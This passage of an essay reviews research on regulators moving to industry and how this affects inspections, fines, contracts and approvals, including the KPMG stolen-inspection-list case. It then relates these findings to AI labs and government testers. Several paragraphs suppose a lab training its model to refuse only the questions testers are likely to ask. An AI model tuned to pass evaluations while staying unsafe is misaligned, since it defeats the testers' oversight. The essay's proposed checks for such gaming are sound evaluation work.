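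The 2019 account equated better inspection results with better audits, but the published study no longer supports that. Inspection deficiencies and restatements are only loosely connected. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, counted 4,668 inspected audits at the largest US firms between 2009 and 2022, and only 37 of them led to a major restatement, according to NACD, an association of company directors. The trade body has an interest in playing down deficiencies, but if its count is even roughly right, a firm could remove most of its deficiencies with hardly any effect on restatements.

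Such small numbers may also help explain why the two research teams disagree. When an outcome is this rare, a study can easily miss a real benefit, and a few unusual clients can make it look as if there is one when there isn't. The teams also used different measures and models. Neither team disputes that former inspectors help firms do well in inspections.

Inspection results can also change because the inspector changes. Deficiencies at the four largest firms fell so sharply between 2024 and 2025 that the odds of it happening by chance were 1 in 14,000, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The post lists the audits, the PCAOB's methods and its attitude to the firms as possible causes. The law firm King & Spalding, in *The SEC's New SOX Group*, describes a steep downturn in PCAOB enforcement, with no public cases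 since the new chair took office. Both academic studies cover firms that were under much more pressure when they began hiring inspectors.

### How KPMG used its recruits

The accounting firm KPMG is the clearest case of a firm that improved its inspection results without improving its work. It later admitted the facts in an SEC order, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). In 2013, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and, as part of that effort, hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had been on the team that inspected KPMG. It made him a partner in the group that dealt with inspections.

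Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. His new superiors at KPMG soon asked for the list. They could do little to change the listed audits, because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two. Instead, they had Sweet explain to some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had selected their audits, so the partners could prepare better answers for the inspectors. They also told him to share what he knew with a consultant who was trying to predict the next year's selections.

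In 2016, KPMG staff obtained a new list. This time they reviewed and revised working papers for audits on which the firm had already issued its reports. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially, but the investors who relied on those audits gained nothing. Staff obtained the list again in 2017, but others at the firm found out and reported it before anyone could alter the papers.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating by its auditors on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The criminal cases against individuals failed after an appeals court ruled in 2022, in another case, that confidential regulatory information of this kind isn't "property" under the federal wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)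 reports that judges then threw out the convictions of Sweet and three others who had pleaded guilty, and that the government dropped its case against the two defendants whom a jury had convicted. The ruling did not change the facts that KPMG had admitted.

The case also weakens the timing test that Hendricks and colleagues used. Sweet arrived in 2015 and KPMG's results improved in 2016, the same delay that the researchers took as a sign of honest training. Inside information goes out of date, but a firm can replace it. Prosecutors said that a second recruit from the PCAOB got fresh information from a former colleague who still worked there. *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, from the SEC, alleged that this colleague was looking for a job at KPMG at the time. A study that included KPMG's 2016 inspection would have counted the tampering as an improvement.

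Much of what Sweet could offer was legitimate, such as explaining which parts of an audit inspectors find weak. A firm that acts on that advice will do better audits. Coaching partners on how to answer an inspector's questions is more doubtful, and using a stolen list is plainly wrong. To outsiders, all three look like an experienced person helping the firm prepare for inspection.

AI labs could face the same problem. A former CAISI or UK AISI tester may know which attacks the agency tries first, or may have seen private questions like those in the DualChem chemistry test. A lab could use that knowledge to fix a general weakness or to train its model to refuse only the questions testers are likely to ask, and either would improve its test results.

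### Direct measures of conduct

The SEC's letters to companies provide a more direct measure. The SEC must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and it writes to the company if staff think a disclosure falls short. The company can then amend the filing or try to persuade the SEC to accept less, such as a promise to improve future filings. Many companies use outside lawyers for this, and some of those lawyers used to work at the SEC.

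Shen and Tan collected the backgrounds of 1,384 such lawyers and studied exchanges from 2005 to 2016. They matched exchanges involving a former SEC lawyer with similar exchanges without one, taking account of the company, the lawyer, the law firm and the issues in the SEC's first letter. Their summary, *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), reports that companies with a former SEC lawyer negotiated more and had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings. If 20 in 100 comparable companies would otherwise have amended, about 15 would do so with a former SEC lawyer. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for the results, so Shen and Tan think familiarity with former colleagues mattered.

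This appears to contradict Atkins's prediction, because the companies resisted correction more successfully. But some of the SEC's initial complaints may have been mistaken, and a lawyer who knows the agency may be better at showing this. In their 2018 draft, which used a smaller sample, Shen and Tan found that these companies had no more restatements, lawsuits or further SEC letters over the next two years than the others. If the lawyers had talked the SEC out of corrections that investors needed, some of the errors should have surfaced later. Shen and Tan instead read the result as a sign that the lawyers' influence lasts, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

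These were also outside lawyers, whom companies pay to argue their side. Someone hired to run a company's compliance department has a different job and may have a different effect. Likewise, a former official who joins a lab's policy team may have a different effect from one who runs its testing.

Nobody appears to have measured whether injuries, pollution, drug side effects or aircraft incidents fall after a company hires a former safety regulator. These are the physical harms that most resemble what people fear from AI. Some environmental research comes close, but *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, for example, is about political ties and how strictly the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces its rules, more than about companies' emissions.

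There is good evidence, however, that pressure from a regulator can make workplaces safer even when a company doesn't hire a former regulator. Companies that California's workplace safety agency inspected at random later had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies it did not inspect, according to Claims Journal's *Study: Safety Inspections Don't Hurt Businesses* (2012). The inspected companies were no more likely to cut jobs, lose sales or go out of business. The random selection matters because the agency usually inspects a workplace after a complaint or an accident. Michael Toffel, one of the researchers, explains in ISHN's *Study: Workplace Safety Inspections Save Lives, Don't Destroy Jobs* that those inspections can't give an unbiased estimate of whether inspecting makes a difference.

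### Firms often hire after trouble

Hires, like ordinary inspections, tend to follow something going wrong, which makes their effect on compliance hard to measure. Audit firms recruited PCAOB staff after bad reports. The banks in Shive and Forster's study seem to have recruited when they already saw a need to cut risk. In Shen and Tan's data, companies with a history of litigation were more likely to use former SEC lawyers. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, found that companies developing genetically modified crops were more likely to form revolving-door ties with the US Department of Agriculture if they had worse records with it.

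Comparing firms that hired a former regulator with firms that were not fined can make the effect of a fine look like the effect of the hire. Suppose a regulator fines ten banks, and the fines alone cause each to cut its violations from 20 a year to 12. Six of the ten also hire a former regulator, who changes nothing. If a researcher compares these six with banks that avoided fines and had 10 violations in both years, the hires appear to have prevented 8 violations a year per bank. Comparing the six with the four fined banks that hired nobody gives the correct estimate of zero, because those four also cut their violations by 8.

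Luck can also make a recruit seem to have helped, since a firm that hires a former regulator after an unusually bad year will often have a better one next anyway. Recruits can look worse than they are if the most troubled firms hire the most former regulators. A comparison at a single point in time will then show that firms with former regulators break more rules, even if every recruit has helped.

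Matching firms on size, history and past violations reduces these errors, but only for differences the researcher can see. A board's decision to take safety more seriously could cause both the hire and the improvement, but it seldom appears in any dataset. A hire could therefore be useful evidence of a firm's intentions even if the recruit achieves little. But after a bad report, a board that only wants to pass its next inspection has as much reason to hire a former regulator as one that wants to improve safety.

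Katic's study counts more directly against the expertise hypothesis. The crop companies got more favourable outcomes from the Department of Agriculture while their future recruit still worked there, but the advantage disappeared once that person joined the company. Katic infers that the companies may not have benefited from the recruits' expertise at all. That may go too far, because expertise could help a company handle its crops more carefully without getting them approved faster.

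### What a convincing study would need

Researchers most need an outcome measure that neither the firm nor the recruit's old agency can easily influence. Injuries recorded by hospitals would be better than fines, and accounting errors exposed by short sellers or journalists would be better than inspection scores. Researchers would also need several years of data from before the hire, to see whether the firm was already improving.

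The comparison firms should have faced the same pressure at the same time. A useful group would be firms that received an equally bad report and then hired an equally senior expert from outside the agency. Hendricks and colleagues' check on recruits from the accounting standards board was a partial version of this comparison.

Even then, the firms that chose a former regulator might differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded. Researchers can't assign officials to companies at random, but some events approximate random assignment. If a government closes an agency's regional office for budget reasons, experienced inspectors need work, and nearby firms can hire them more easily than distant firms can. A researcher could then compare later accidents at nearby and distant firms under the same rules. The closure would also reduce inspections in the region, so the study would have to separate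 the effect of fewer inspections from the effect of the hires.

It would help to know what each recruit did, because a study that groups a chief risk officer with a lobbyist may find no average effect even when one has reduced violations and the other has helped to hide them.

There are too few frontier AI labs for a study of this kind, but the KPMG case suggests a simpler check on a single lab. Testers could run two sets of tests of similar difficulty on its models, one that the agency used while the recruit worked there and one that it wrote after the recruit left. If the recruit has helped the lab make its models safer, results should improve on both sets. Improvement on only the old tests would suggest that the lab had just learned how to pass them.

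## Do agencies treat a firm more gently after it hires one of their own?

An agency can favour a firm by fining it less, approving its products sooner, paying it more or adopting its suggestions for new rules. Researchers have looked for all four at organisations that hire former officials. They have found signs of favourable treatment in government contracts and product approvals, none in the text of new rules, and no reliable evidence on fines. Some of the favourable treatment came before the hire, while the official still worked for the government.

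### Who moves, and when firms hire them

The broadest evidence comes from the 2025 published version of *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 US firms between 2000 and 2018. In an average year, about half of the firms had at least one person who had worked for one of 187 executive-branch agencies. Emery and Faccio call all these people "former regulators", but the Department of Defense, which deals with companies mainly as a customer, supplied recent leavers to the most firms, followed by the Federal Reserve.

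Many of these people had left government long before they joined the firm, so Emery and Faccio concentrated on those who joined within two years of leaving an agency. About 18% of firms had such a recruit, and half of these recruits had moved within about five weeks. People who took more than two years make a useful comparison group. They had typically been out of the agency for 14 years, so their contacts and their knowledge of its rules were probably out of date.

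Firms tend to hire more people from an agency soon after it tightens its rules. Emery and Faccio counted the phrases in federal regulations that impose a duty or a ban on each industry. In the year after a large increase (one standard deviation), firms appointed 16% to 29% more people from the agency responsible, depending on the controls used. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison and is only weakly significant. Software publishers were among the least regulated industries, with an average of 276 such phrases, compared with 70,175 for makers of pesticides and fertilisers. An AI lab that hires officials as the first AI laws arrive is therefore acting much like firms in other industries.

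### Contracts before and after the hire

Emery and Faccio then used an event study to see whether firms won more contracts from an agency after appointing someone who had recently left it. They compared each year around the appointment with the period three or more years before it. They also controlled for the firm's contracts with other agencies in the same year and for the agency's business with the firm's industry. If a shipbuilder hired from the Navy, for example, they checked whether its Navy contracts grew by more than its other government work and by more than other shipbuilders' Navy contracts.

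On average, a firm had a 2.75% chance of winning a contract from a given agency in a given year. In the year after an appointment, the chance was 2.2 percentage points higher than in the earlier period, and three or more years later it was still about 2 points higher. Firms that appointed people who had left the agency long before saw no such increase. Emery and Faccio conclude that firms gain from up-to-date knowledge or contacts, although they can't separate the two with their data.

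But the chance of a contract was already 2.1 points higher in the year before the appointment, so most of the increase came before the former official joined. Emery and Faccio think firms probably appoint former officials when they expect to do more business with an agency and need someone to manage it. When they compared these firms with similar ones that hadn't appointed a former official, the early increase shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, but the later increase remained.

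The early increase could also mean that some officials did favours for a future employer. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, received a nine-month jail sentence for inflating the price of a contract to lease aircraft from Boeing, which later hired her. Emery and Faccio examined presidential appointees who moved to firms in the year after a presidential election. These officials had the power to do favours, and many would have expected to lose their posts. The firms they joined had not won significantly more contracts before hiring them, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

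There is clearer evidence of a cost to the government after contracts were signed. Firms without a recent recruit from the agency obtained a price increase on 0.86% of their contracts, and the average increase was 188% of the original price. For firms with a recent recruit, Emery and Faccio put the figures at 2.10% and 238%. The extra cost is therefore about 3.4% of the original value:

(2.10% × 238%) − (0.86% × 188%) ≈ 3.4%

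Across the $813 billion of contracts that these firms signed, this increase comes to about $27.5 billion over the period. That total may be too high, because the calculation applies the same percentage to contracts of all sizes, and larger contracts in the same data had much smaller percentage increases.

The difference was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which agencies mostly use for straightforward purchases, so more complicated work is unlikely to explain it. Officials may have been more willing to agree to increases for firms that employed a former colleague. The recruits may also have known how to make a successful request, in which case the agency might have agreed to the same request from anyone.

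Emery and Faccio also cite research by Cen and colleagues, who found that firms employing people with executive-branch experience received a disproportionate share of tariff exemptions. The same two explanations apply to this finding.

### What became of the finding on fines

The published article does not analyze fines, although earlier versions did. In an early draft of *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, written for a 2021 conference, Emery and Faccio used a much larger sample of 373,011 firms, most of them private. They took data on fines from Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties of $5,000 or more, and matched it to 41 agencies.

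They found that firms tended to hire from an agency in a year when it fined them unusually often, and that fines fell the following year. They then split the firms in half by how likely they seemed to cheat. They did so in six ways, using measures such as corruption convictions in the firm's home state, the size of its past fines and its record of accounting misstatements. In five of the six, fines fell significantly in the half that seemed more likely to cheat. The falls were large, since these firms had roughly a 1.5% to 2% chance of a fine from a given agency each year and the estimated reductions ranged from 0.7 to 2 percentage points. The other half had no such reduction.

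Emery and Faccio checked whether the firms had simply started to behave better. For firms that hired from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they compared toxic chemical releases before and after the hire. They found no improvement and a few weak signs of an increase. They concluded that some firms were using former officials to "cheat the system".

A later draft of *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, also from 2021, casts doubt on the fall in fines. The first draft looked at changes from one year to the next, so a return to normal after an unusually bad year would count as a fall. In the later draft, Emery and Faccio compared fines with their level several years before the hire. Fines rose sharply in the year of the hire and then returned to their usual level, with no significant drop below it. Emery and Faccio no longer divided firms by their tendency to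 cheat, so they didn't directly test the original claim about those firms.

That draft also contained two results that support different explanations. Fines rose for a time after a former official left the firm, which suggests that the official had been keeping them down, through better compliance or some other means. When officials moved just after a presidential election, fines on their new employers had been unusually low the year before, which fits the quid pro quo hypothesis.

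None of this is in the published article, so the claim that cheating-prone firms escape fines by hiring former officials rests on an early draft. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lower fines for banks after a hire.

The results on contracts also call for some caution. In the later 2021 draft, Emery and Faccio reported that firms renegotiated contracts less often after appointing a former official, the opposite of what they published. The draft covered many more firms, and it covered contracts signed the year after an appointment instead of all contracts signed while the former official was at the firm. Because the direction of the result changed along with these choices, the $27.5 billion figure is better treated as a sign that the cost could be large than as a measurement of it.

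### Faster approvals just before the move

Research on genetically modified crops gives stronger grounds for suspicion. Katic and Kim (2024), in *Caught in the Revolving Door*, studied US Department of Agriculture officials who became lobbyists, either in-house at a crop company or at an outside lobbying firm. Companies got new crops approved faster immediately before an official joined them as an in-house lobbyist. They had no advantage earlier or, as in Katic's 2015 thesis, after the official moved.

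This timing suggests that officials favour a likely employer before taking the job, more than it suggests that companies gain from a recruit's expertise or contacts. The advantage also appeared only for in-house jobs, which fits this explanation. An official who expects to join an outside lobbying firm doesn't yet know which companies will be clients, and so has less reason to favour any of them.

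There are more innocent explanations. A company with good scientists might both get its crops approved quickly and be an attractive place to work, but then its approvals should have been fast for years before and after the official moved. An official might also come to admire a company while handling one unusually strong application, and then apply for a job there. That would produce a short run of fast approvals without any favouritism, and the timing can't rule it out. Faster approval also doesn't mean that the department let through unsafe crops.

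The timing can also mislead anyone who compares a firm's treatment just before a hire with its treatment just after. Suppose approval normally takes 12 months, falls to 8 months shortly before an official leaves for the company, and then returns to 12. The comparison would suggest that the hire slowed approvals by four months. A researcher needs data from well before the move to see that the eight-month approvals were unusual.

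For someone judging an AI lab's hire, this makes the official's last months in government more important than anything the agency does later. Cooling-off periods and other rules that begin when an official leaves don't directly cover those months. If a lab hires a government tester, outsiders would want to know which of the lab's models that person tested in the previous year and when the two sides first discussed a job.

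### Lobbyists and the text of federal rules

Former officials could also help their new employers shape the rules. Before a US agency adopts a regulation, it must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to them. Groups often suggest specific wording, and agencies sometimes copy it into the final rule. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas used this copying to measure influence. With plagiarism-detection software, they compared 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups had submitted to 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016 with the corresponding final rules. They counted the words in every matching phrase of at least six words, and allowed for wording that was already in the proposal.

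Groups that employed more former federal officials as lobbyists were no more successful at getting their wording adopted, and neither were groups whose lobbyists had worked in federal agencies. The second result surprised Dwidar and Thomas, who had expected inside knowledge of rule-making to help. They cite an older survey in which nearly 90% of lobbyists who had worked in government said their inside knowledge of how it makes decisions helped them in their later careers.

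This is useful but limited evidence against the idea that former officials can get whatever they want from their old colleagues. Of the 749 lobbyists in the study, 418 had worked for the federal government, mostly in Congress or the White House, and only 49 had worked in a federal agency. The main statistical models use only 610 observations. With so few former agency staff, the study could easily miss a modest advantage.

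Former officials may also do most of their work before an agency publishes a proposal, when it consults selected groups privately. A lobbyist who knows the staff may hear about a planned rule early enough to change it, and the lobbyist's group would then have less to ask for in its public comment. Dwidar and Thomas acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that they can't measure whether groups succeed in getting a rule dropped, although agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposals in the study's data.

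Agencies may find it hard to favour anyone when they respond to public comments, because they have to explain their responses in writing and a court may review them. Crop approvals and contract prices concern one company at a time, and outsiders have less chance to object. AI testing is more like these decisions, because it happens largely in private.

### When officials come from the industry

Officials who used to work in an industry may also go easy on firms they know. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee examined this among SEC staff who review companies' financial statements. One of the three summarises their study, due to appear in *The Accounting Review*, in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. Reviewers who had worked for an accounting firm, such as Deloitte, were less likely to detect errors in statements that the firm had audited.

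These reviewers were not examining their former employer, and they had no financial interest in the outcome. The effect faded as they spent more years at the SEC. The summary attributes the effect to professional loyalty, which weakens as people adopt the habits of their new workplace. Shared training might also explain it. Someone who learned to audit at Deloitte may overlook the same things as Deloitte's current auditors, without wishing to protect anybody. Telling reviewers to be impartial might reduce favouritism but would not correct a blind spot. A second reviewer with a different background would help with both.

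Older research on officials who came from industry is mixed. Emery and Faccio describe two studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting. Gormley found in 1979 that hiring commissioners from the industry was associated with more decisions in the industry's favour, but Cohen found in 1986 that commissioners' backgrounds explained little of how they voted. In agriculture, Katic's 2015 thesis reports that crop companies got more favourable outcomes when their former employees worked at the agriculture department.

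Bodies that test AI models have to take this seriously because they recruit from the labs they test. They have good reason to, since someone who has worked on a lab's safeguards knows where they are likely to fail, and few people outside the industry have comparable experience. Katic argues that agencies also hire from industry to win its support, particularly when they lack resources and depend on firms to cooperate voluntarily. CAISI and UK AISI are in that position.

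Someone recently hired from a lab may nevertheless share its assumptions about which risks matter, or about when a safeguard is good enough. The SEC study suggests that keeping such people away from tests of their former employer's own models would not be enough. A start-up whose product runs on the lab's model, or a rival that has adopted the lab's testing methods, might be the equivalent of a company that Deloitte audits. A small agency may have only a few people able to run a particular test, so it would struggle to keep new recruits away from all of these companies.

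A testing body can check for the problem more easily than the SEC can, because it can give the same model to two teams, one that includes the lab's former staff and one that doesn't, with the same access and time. It would need to repeat this over several models, since one team may just be better than the other. If the first team regularly found fewer serious flaws, the testing body would know it had a problem, though not whether loyalty or shared training was the cause. If the first team found more, the former staff's experience would be worth having.

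### What fewer fines can mean

Even if researchers agreed that fines fall after a firm hires a former official, they would still have to explain why. For an agency to fine a firm, the firm has to break a rule, the agency has to find out, and officials have to decide to punish it. The expected number of fines is therefore:

Fines = violations × share the agency finds × share of those it punishes

A firm receives fewer fines if it commits fewer violations, if the agency finds a smaller share of them, or if the agency punishes a smaller share of those it finds. In the invented example below, a firm commits 20 violations a year. The agency finds half of them and punishes 60% of those, so the firm receives 6 fines. After the firm hires a former official, it receives 3.

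| Invented figures | Before the hire | Better conduct | Gentler treatment | Better concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share the agency finds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Violations the agency finds | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of those it punishes | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Fines | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row can't tell the last three columns apart. If the agency also records violations it finds but doesn't punish, the researcher can identify gentler treatment, because the agency still finds 10 violations. A stricter test is to compare penalties for the same offence at firms with and without a former official, since a lenient agency would give lighter penalties to the firms that have one.

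The agency finds 5 violations whether a firm behaves better or hides its violations better, so researchers need evidence from outside the enforcement process to tell which happened. In their early draft, Emery and Faccio looked for it in data on toxic chemical releases. If firms had received fewer fines from the EPA because they were cleaner, their releases should have fallen. The test was imperfect, because companies report the releases themselves and many releases are legal. A firm might also have received fewer fines because it corrected its paperwork or waste storage, without emitting less.

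An agency can also go easy on a firm by inspecting it less thoroughly. It would then find fewer violations, as it would if the firm had become better at hiding them. The number and length of inspections would help to show which had happened. The agency could also send inspectors from a different office who have never worked with the recruit. If they find many more violations than the usual inspectors do, the usual inspectors have probably been too lenient. Concealment becomes more likely if they also find few violations but accidents and complaints from the firm's employees continue as before.

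Researchers can also check whether a firm's advantage lasts after the recruit's former colleagues leave the agency, while the recruit is still at the firm. If the advantage disappears, it probably depended on personal contacts. If it lasts, the recruit's knowledge is the more likely explanation. That knowledge could help the firm either comply or avoid detection, so this comparison works best alongside an independent measure of harm.

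CAISI and UK AISI don't issue fines, so the closest equivalent is the number of flaws they find in a lab's models. If that number fell after the lab hired one of their testers, the models might be safer, the remaining testers might be trying less hard, or the lab might have learned where the testers look. Records of the hours testers spent on each model and the access they had would show whether the effort had changed. The EU AI Office is better placed to collect useful data because it is only beginning to enforce its rules. It could record its information requests, model evaluations, findings and penalties for each company from the start, along with the dates when any of its staff left to join that company.

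## Does the prospect of an industry job change how officials regulate?

When a firm hires former regulators, current officials can change how they regulate to improve their own chances of a job. De Chiara and Schwarz's model suggests that this incentive makes them more lenient, while Che's model suggests that it can make them stricter.

Most studies compare officials who later left for industry with those who stayed. But firms choose whom to hire, and if they prefer strict officials, the leavers will look strict even if none of them changed their behaviour to get a job. It would be better to find out how much officials value an outside job while they still work for the government. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) does this with US payroll records.

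### Officials who hold down their own pay

US law bars senior federal staff from contacting their old agency on behalf of a new employer, or representing or advising foreign entities, for a year after they leave. In 2021, these limits applied to staff with a base salary of $172,400 or more. An official who hopes to become a lobbyist therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold, by turning down a promotion or accepting a smaller pay rise. Someone who would otherwise earn $175,000 has to give up a little over $2,600 a year to do so.

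If enough officials do this, more salaries than normal will fall just below the line and fewer just above it. Economists call this pattern "bunching". The invented figures below illustrate it for an agency where each $1,000 salary band would normally contain 10 people.

| Salary | Staff expected | Actual staff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 below the line | 50 | 80 |
| Up to $6,000 above the line | 60 | 30 |
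| $6,000 to $12,000 above the line | 60 | 60 |

Sixty people would be expected to earn just above the pay threshold, but only 30 do, and 30 more than expected earn just below it. Half of those affected have therefore held down their pay. There is no shortfall more than $6,000 above the threshold, so that is roughly the most anyone was willing to give up.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to each agency's salaries, leaving out those close to the line. They also allowed for staff who cluster at the top of a pay grade while they wait for promotion. They used about 22 million payroll records from 2004 to 2021, each covering one person for one year.

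Clear bunching appears in 33 of the 166 agencies large enough to study, including the SEC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Environmental Protection Agency is among the 133 without it. The 33 agencies tend to have more freedom to write rules and bring lawsuits, and the industries that lobby them pay better. In these agencies, an estimated 49% of staff respond to the limit, and the most they will give up averages about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary.

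Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the 49% figure from people whose pay would otherwise have been slightly above the threshold, but they apply it to the whole agency. Only 4.3% of the employees they could track in these agencies ever earned between the threshold and $5,000 below it. Most of the others never had to choose whether to stay below it, so their pay is not evidence of whether they wanted an industry job.

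The theory behind the estimate also gives the share of salary that an official should be willing to sacrifice:

Share of salary given up = λθτ / (r − μ)

λ is the yearly chance of an industry offer, and τ is the share of future industry earnings that the limit would cost. The official discounts future income at rate r, and pay grows at rate μ. θ is industry pay relative to government pay, adjusted for anything else the official would gain or lose by leaving, such as a sense of public purpose. Suppose the chance of an offer is 5%, industry pays 1.5 times as much as government, and the official would lose one of 27 remaining years of work to the limit. With r at 10% and μ at 4%, the official would give up about 4.6% of salary, or $8,000 at the 2021 threshold. If industry paid three times as much as government, the sacrifice would double.

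Several checks suggest that the bunching is deliberate. SEC staff were exempt from the limit until 2014, and they began to bunch only when the exemption ended. Bunching also increased at agencies that had to write new rules after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of US financial regulation. Writing those rules probably made their staff more attractive to industry. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 below the real one, staff at only two agencies appeared to bunch.

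Staff who had at some point earned just below the line were not simply weaker employees whose careers had stalled. Over their careers, they received nearly 30% more promotions than others on similar pay, but they advanced more slowly as they approached the line. Those who left government were also much more likely than others who left to become lobbyists. Congressional staff face a similar salary-based limit on lobbying, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that they also keep their pay just below it.

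The existence of bunching is more certain than its size. In a draft from July 2023, three months before the version with the 49% figure, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 31% of staff responded and gave up 15% of their potential pay. Both drafts support the conclusion that many officials will give up pay to keep their options open, but 49% and 7.4% are rough estimates.

### Does wanting the job lead to leniency?

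An official can want an industry job without doing favours to get it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for such favours at the SEC. The end of the exemption in 2014 made outside jobs less valuable to lawyers above the line, but not to those below it. If hope of such a job had made lawyers lenient, those above the line should have become stricter after the change.

The study tracked 609 enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the pay threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, there was no significant difference in enforcement between lawyers just above the threshold and those just below. Afterwards, those above it enforced more than those below. They were more likely to lead a case, allege fraud, ask for a freeze on a defendant's assets and bring cases that the other side contested.

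In a summary for ProMarket, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao describe officials who bunch as "pursuing fewer enforcement actions", but the test found a relative rise in enforcement among lawyers who did not bunch. It didn't track which lawyers later took industry jobs.

The test is also weaker because lawyers could choose which side of the line to be on. The share who earned just below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. Those shares imply that only about 60 of the study's 1,502 yearly records are for lawyers above the line after 2014. These lawyers were probably the least interested in leaving, and they may always have been stricter. If so, the new limit separated them from colleagues who wanted to leave but didn't change how anyone worked. That would still suggest that lawyers who hope to leave enforce less, but it would be weaker evidence that limits on later jobs make them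 enforce more.

The evidence on rules is weaker still. The 33 agencies with bunching had about 15% fewer regulations that require paperwork than the others, and companies spent less time complying with them. But a bank supervisor and an environmental agency would require different amounts of paperwork whatever their staff hoped to do next. In the July draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the gap at 51% and acknowledged that the features that lead an agency's staff to bunch could also make its rules less burdensome. Less paperwork also doesn't necessarily mean less protection for the public.

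They then used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if the government changed the limit or watched its officials more closely.

| Change in policy | Leniency | Supply of people to government jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year limit instead of one | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
| No limit | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.18% |
| Leniency costs officials twice as much, for example because they are twice as likely to be caught | Falls 50.2% | Falls 4.1% |

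Changing the limit has little effect in the model because officials can avoid it by keeping their pay down. With a two-year limit, they would give up almost twice as much salary to do so. Closer monitoring reduces leniency much more because officials can't avoid it in the same way, but it also makes the job less attractive. These estimates assume that leniency raises an official's later pay, so they aren't evidence that it does. If the assumption is right, they can help to compare policies.

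### Lawyers and bank supervisors who left

Studies of officials who left for industry often find that they had been tougher regulators. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

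Counting wins would have revealed little because 93% of the cases settled, so deHaan and colleagues looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging the chief executive is a useful sign of toughness because it can antagonise influential people who might affect the SEC lawyer's career.

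As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms obtained more money in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that a lawyer's future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely. This result fits the expertise hypothesis, because these firms had the most use for someone who understood SEC enforcement.

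Some outcomes were weaker, however, when the lawyers who later joined these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may have been worth more in those cases.

The data also cover only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer could do a future employer's client a much larger favour by not bringing a case, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies that it investigates but doesn't charge. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases that had attracted heavy press coverage, where they assumed that lawyers had less freedom to drop the matter. Any favours in these cases should then have shown up as lighter charges, but they found no sign of this. deHaan told Chicago Booth that lawyers might also have improved their records by choosing the cases that looked easiest to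 win.

Lucca and colleagues found that more bank supervisors left, and more people joined the regulators, during periods of intense enforcement. They suggest that people join to learn the rules and leave when banks will pay for that knowledge.

The study covered more than 35,000 careers, using data from a professional networking site. Pathe (2014), in *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street*, points out that top people may not keep such profiles up to date. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, cautioned that the results don't rule out favours in individual cases. The study compares flows of staff with the amount of enforcement in each state, so it can't show whether the supervisors who left had been stricter than those who stayed.

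### Agency heads

Among the heads of federal agencies, industry careers are linked to active regulation, according to a study by Duchin and Wang of the people who ran 50 agencies between 2000 and 2022. Kalmenovitz has since joined the study as a third author, although his work on bunching suggests the opposite. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) summarises the study, but gives the sample size as about 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another.

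In one study, agency heads count as revolving-door regulators only if they worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency. Under these heads, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year than under other heads and collected several times as much in penalties. They also issued about 17% more rules, weighted by importance, though the evidence for this is weaker. These comparisons account for lasting differences between agencies and for changes over time that affected all of them.

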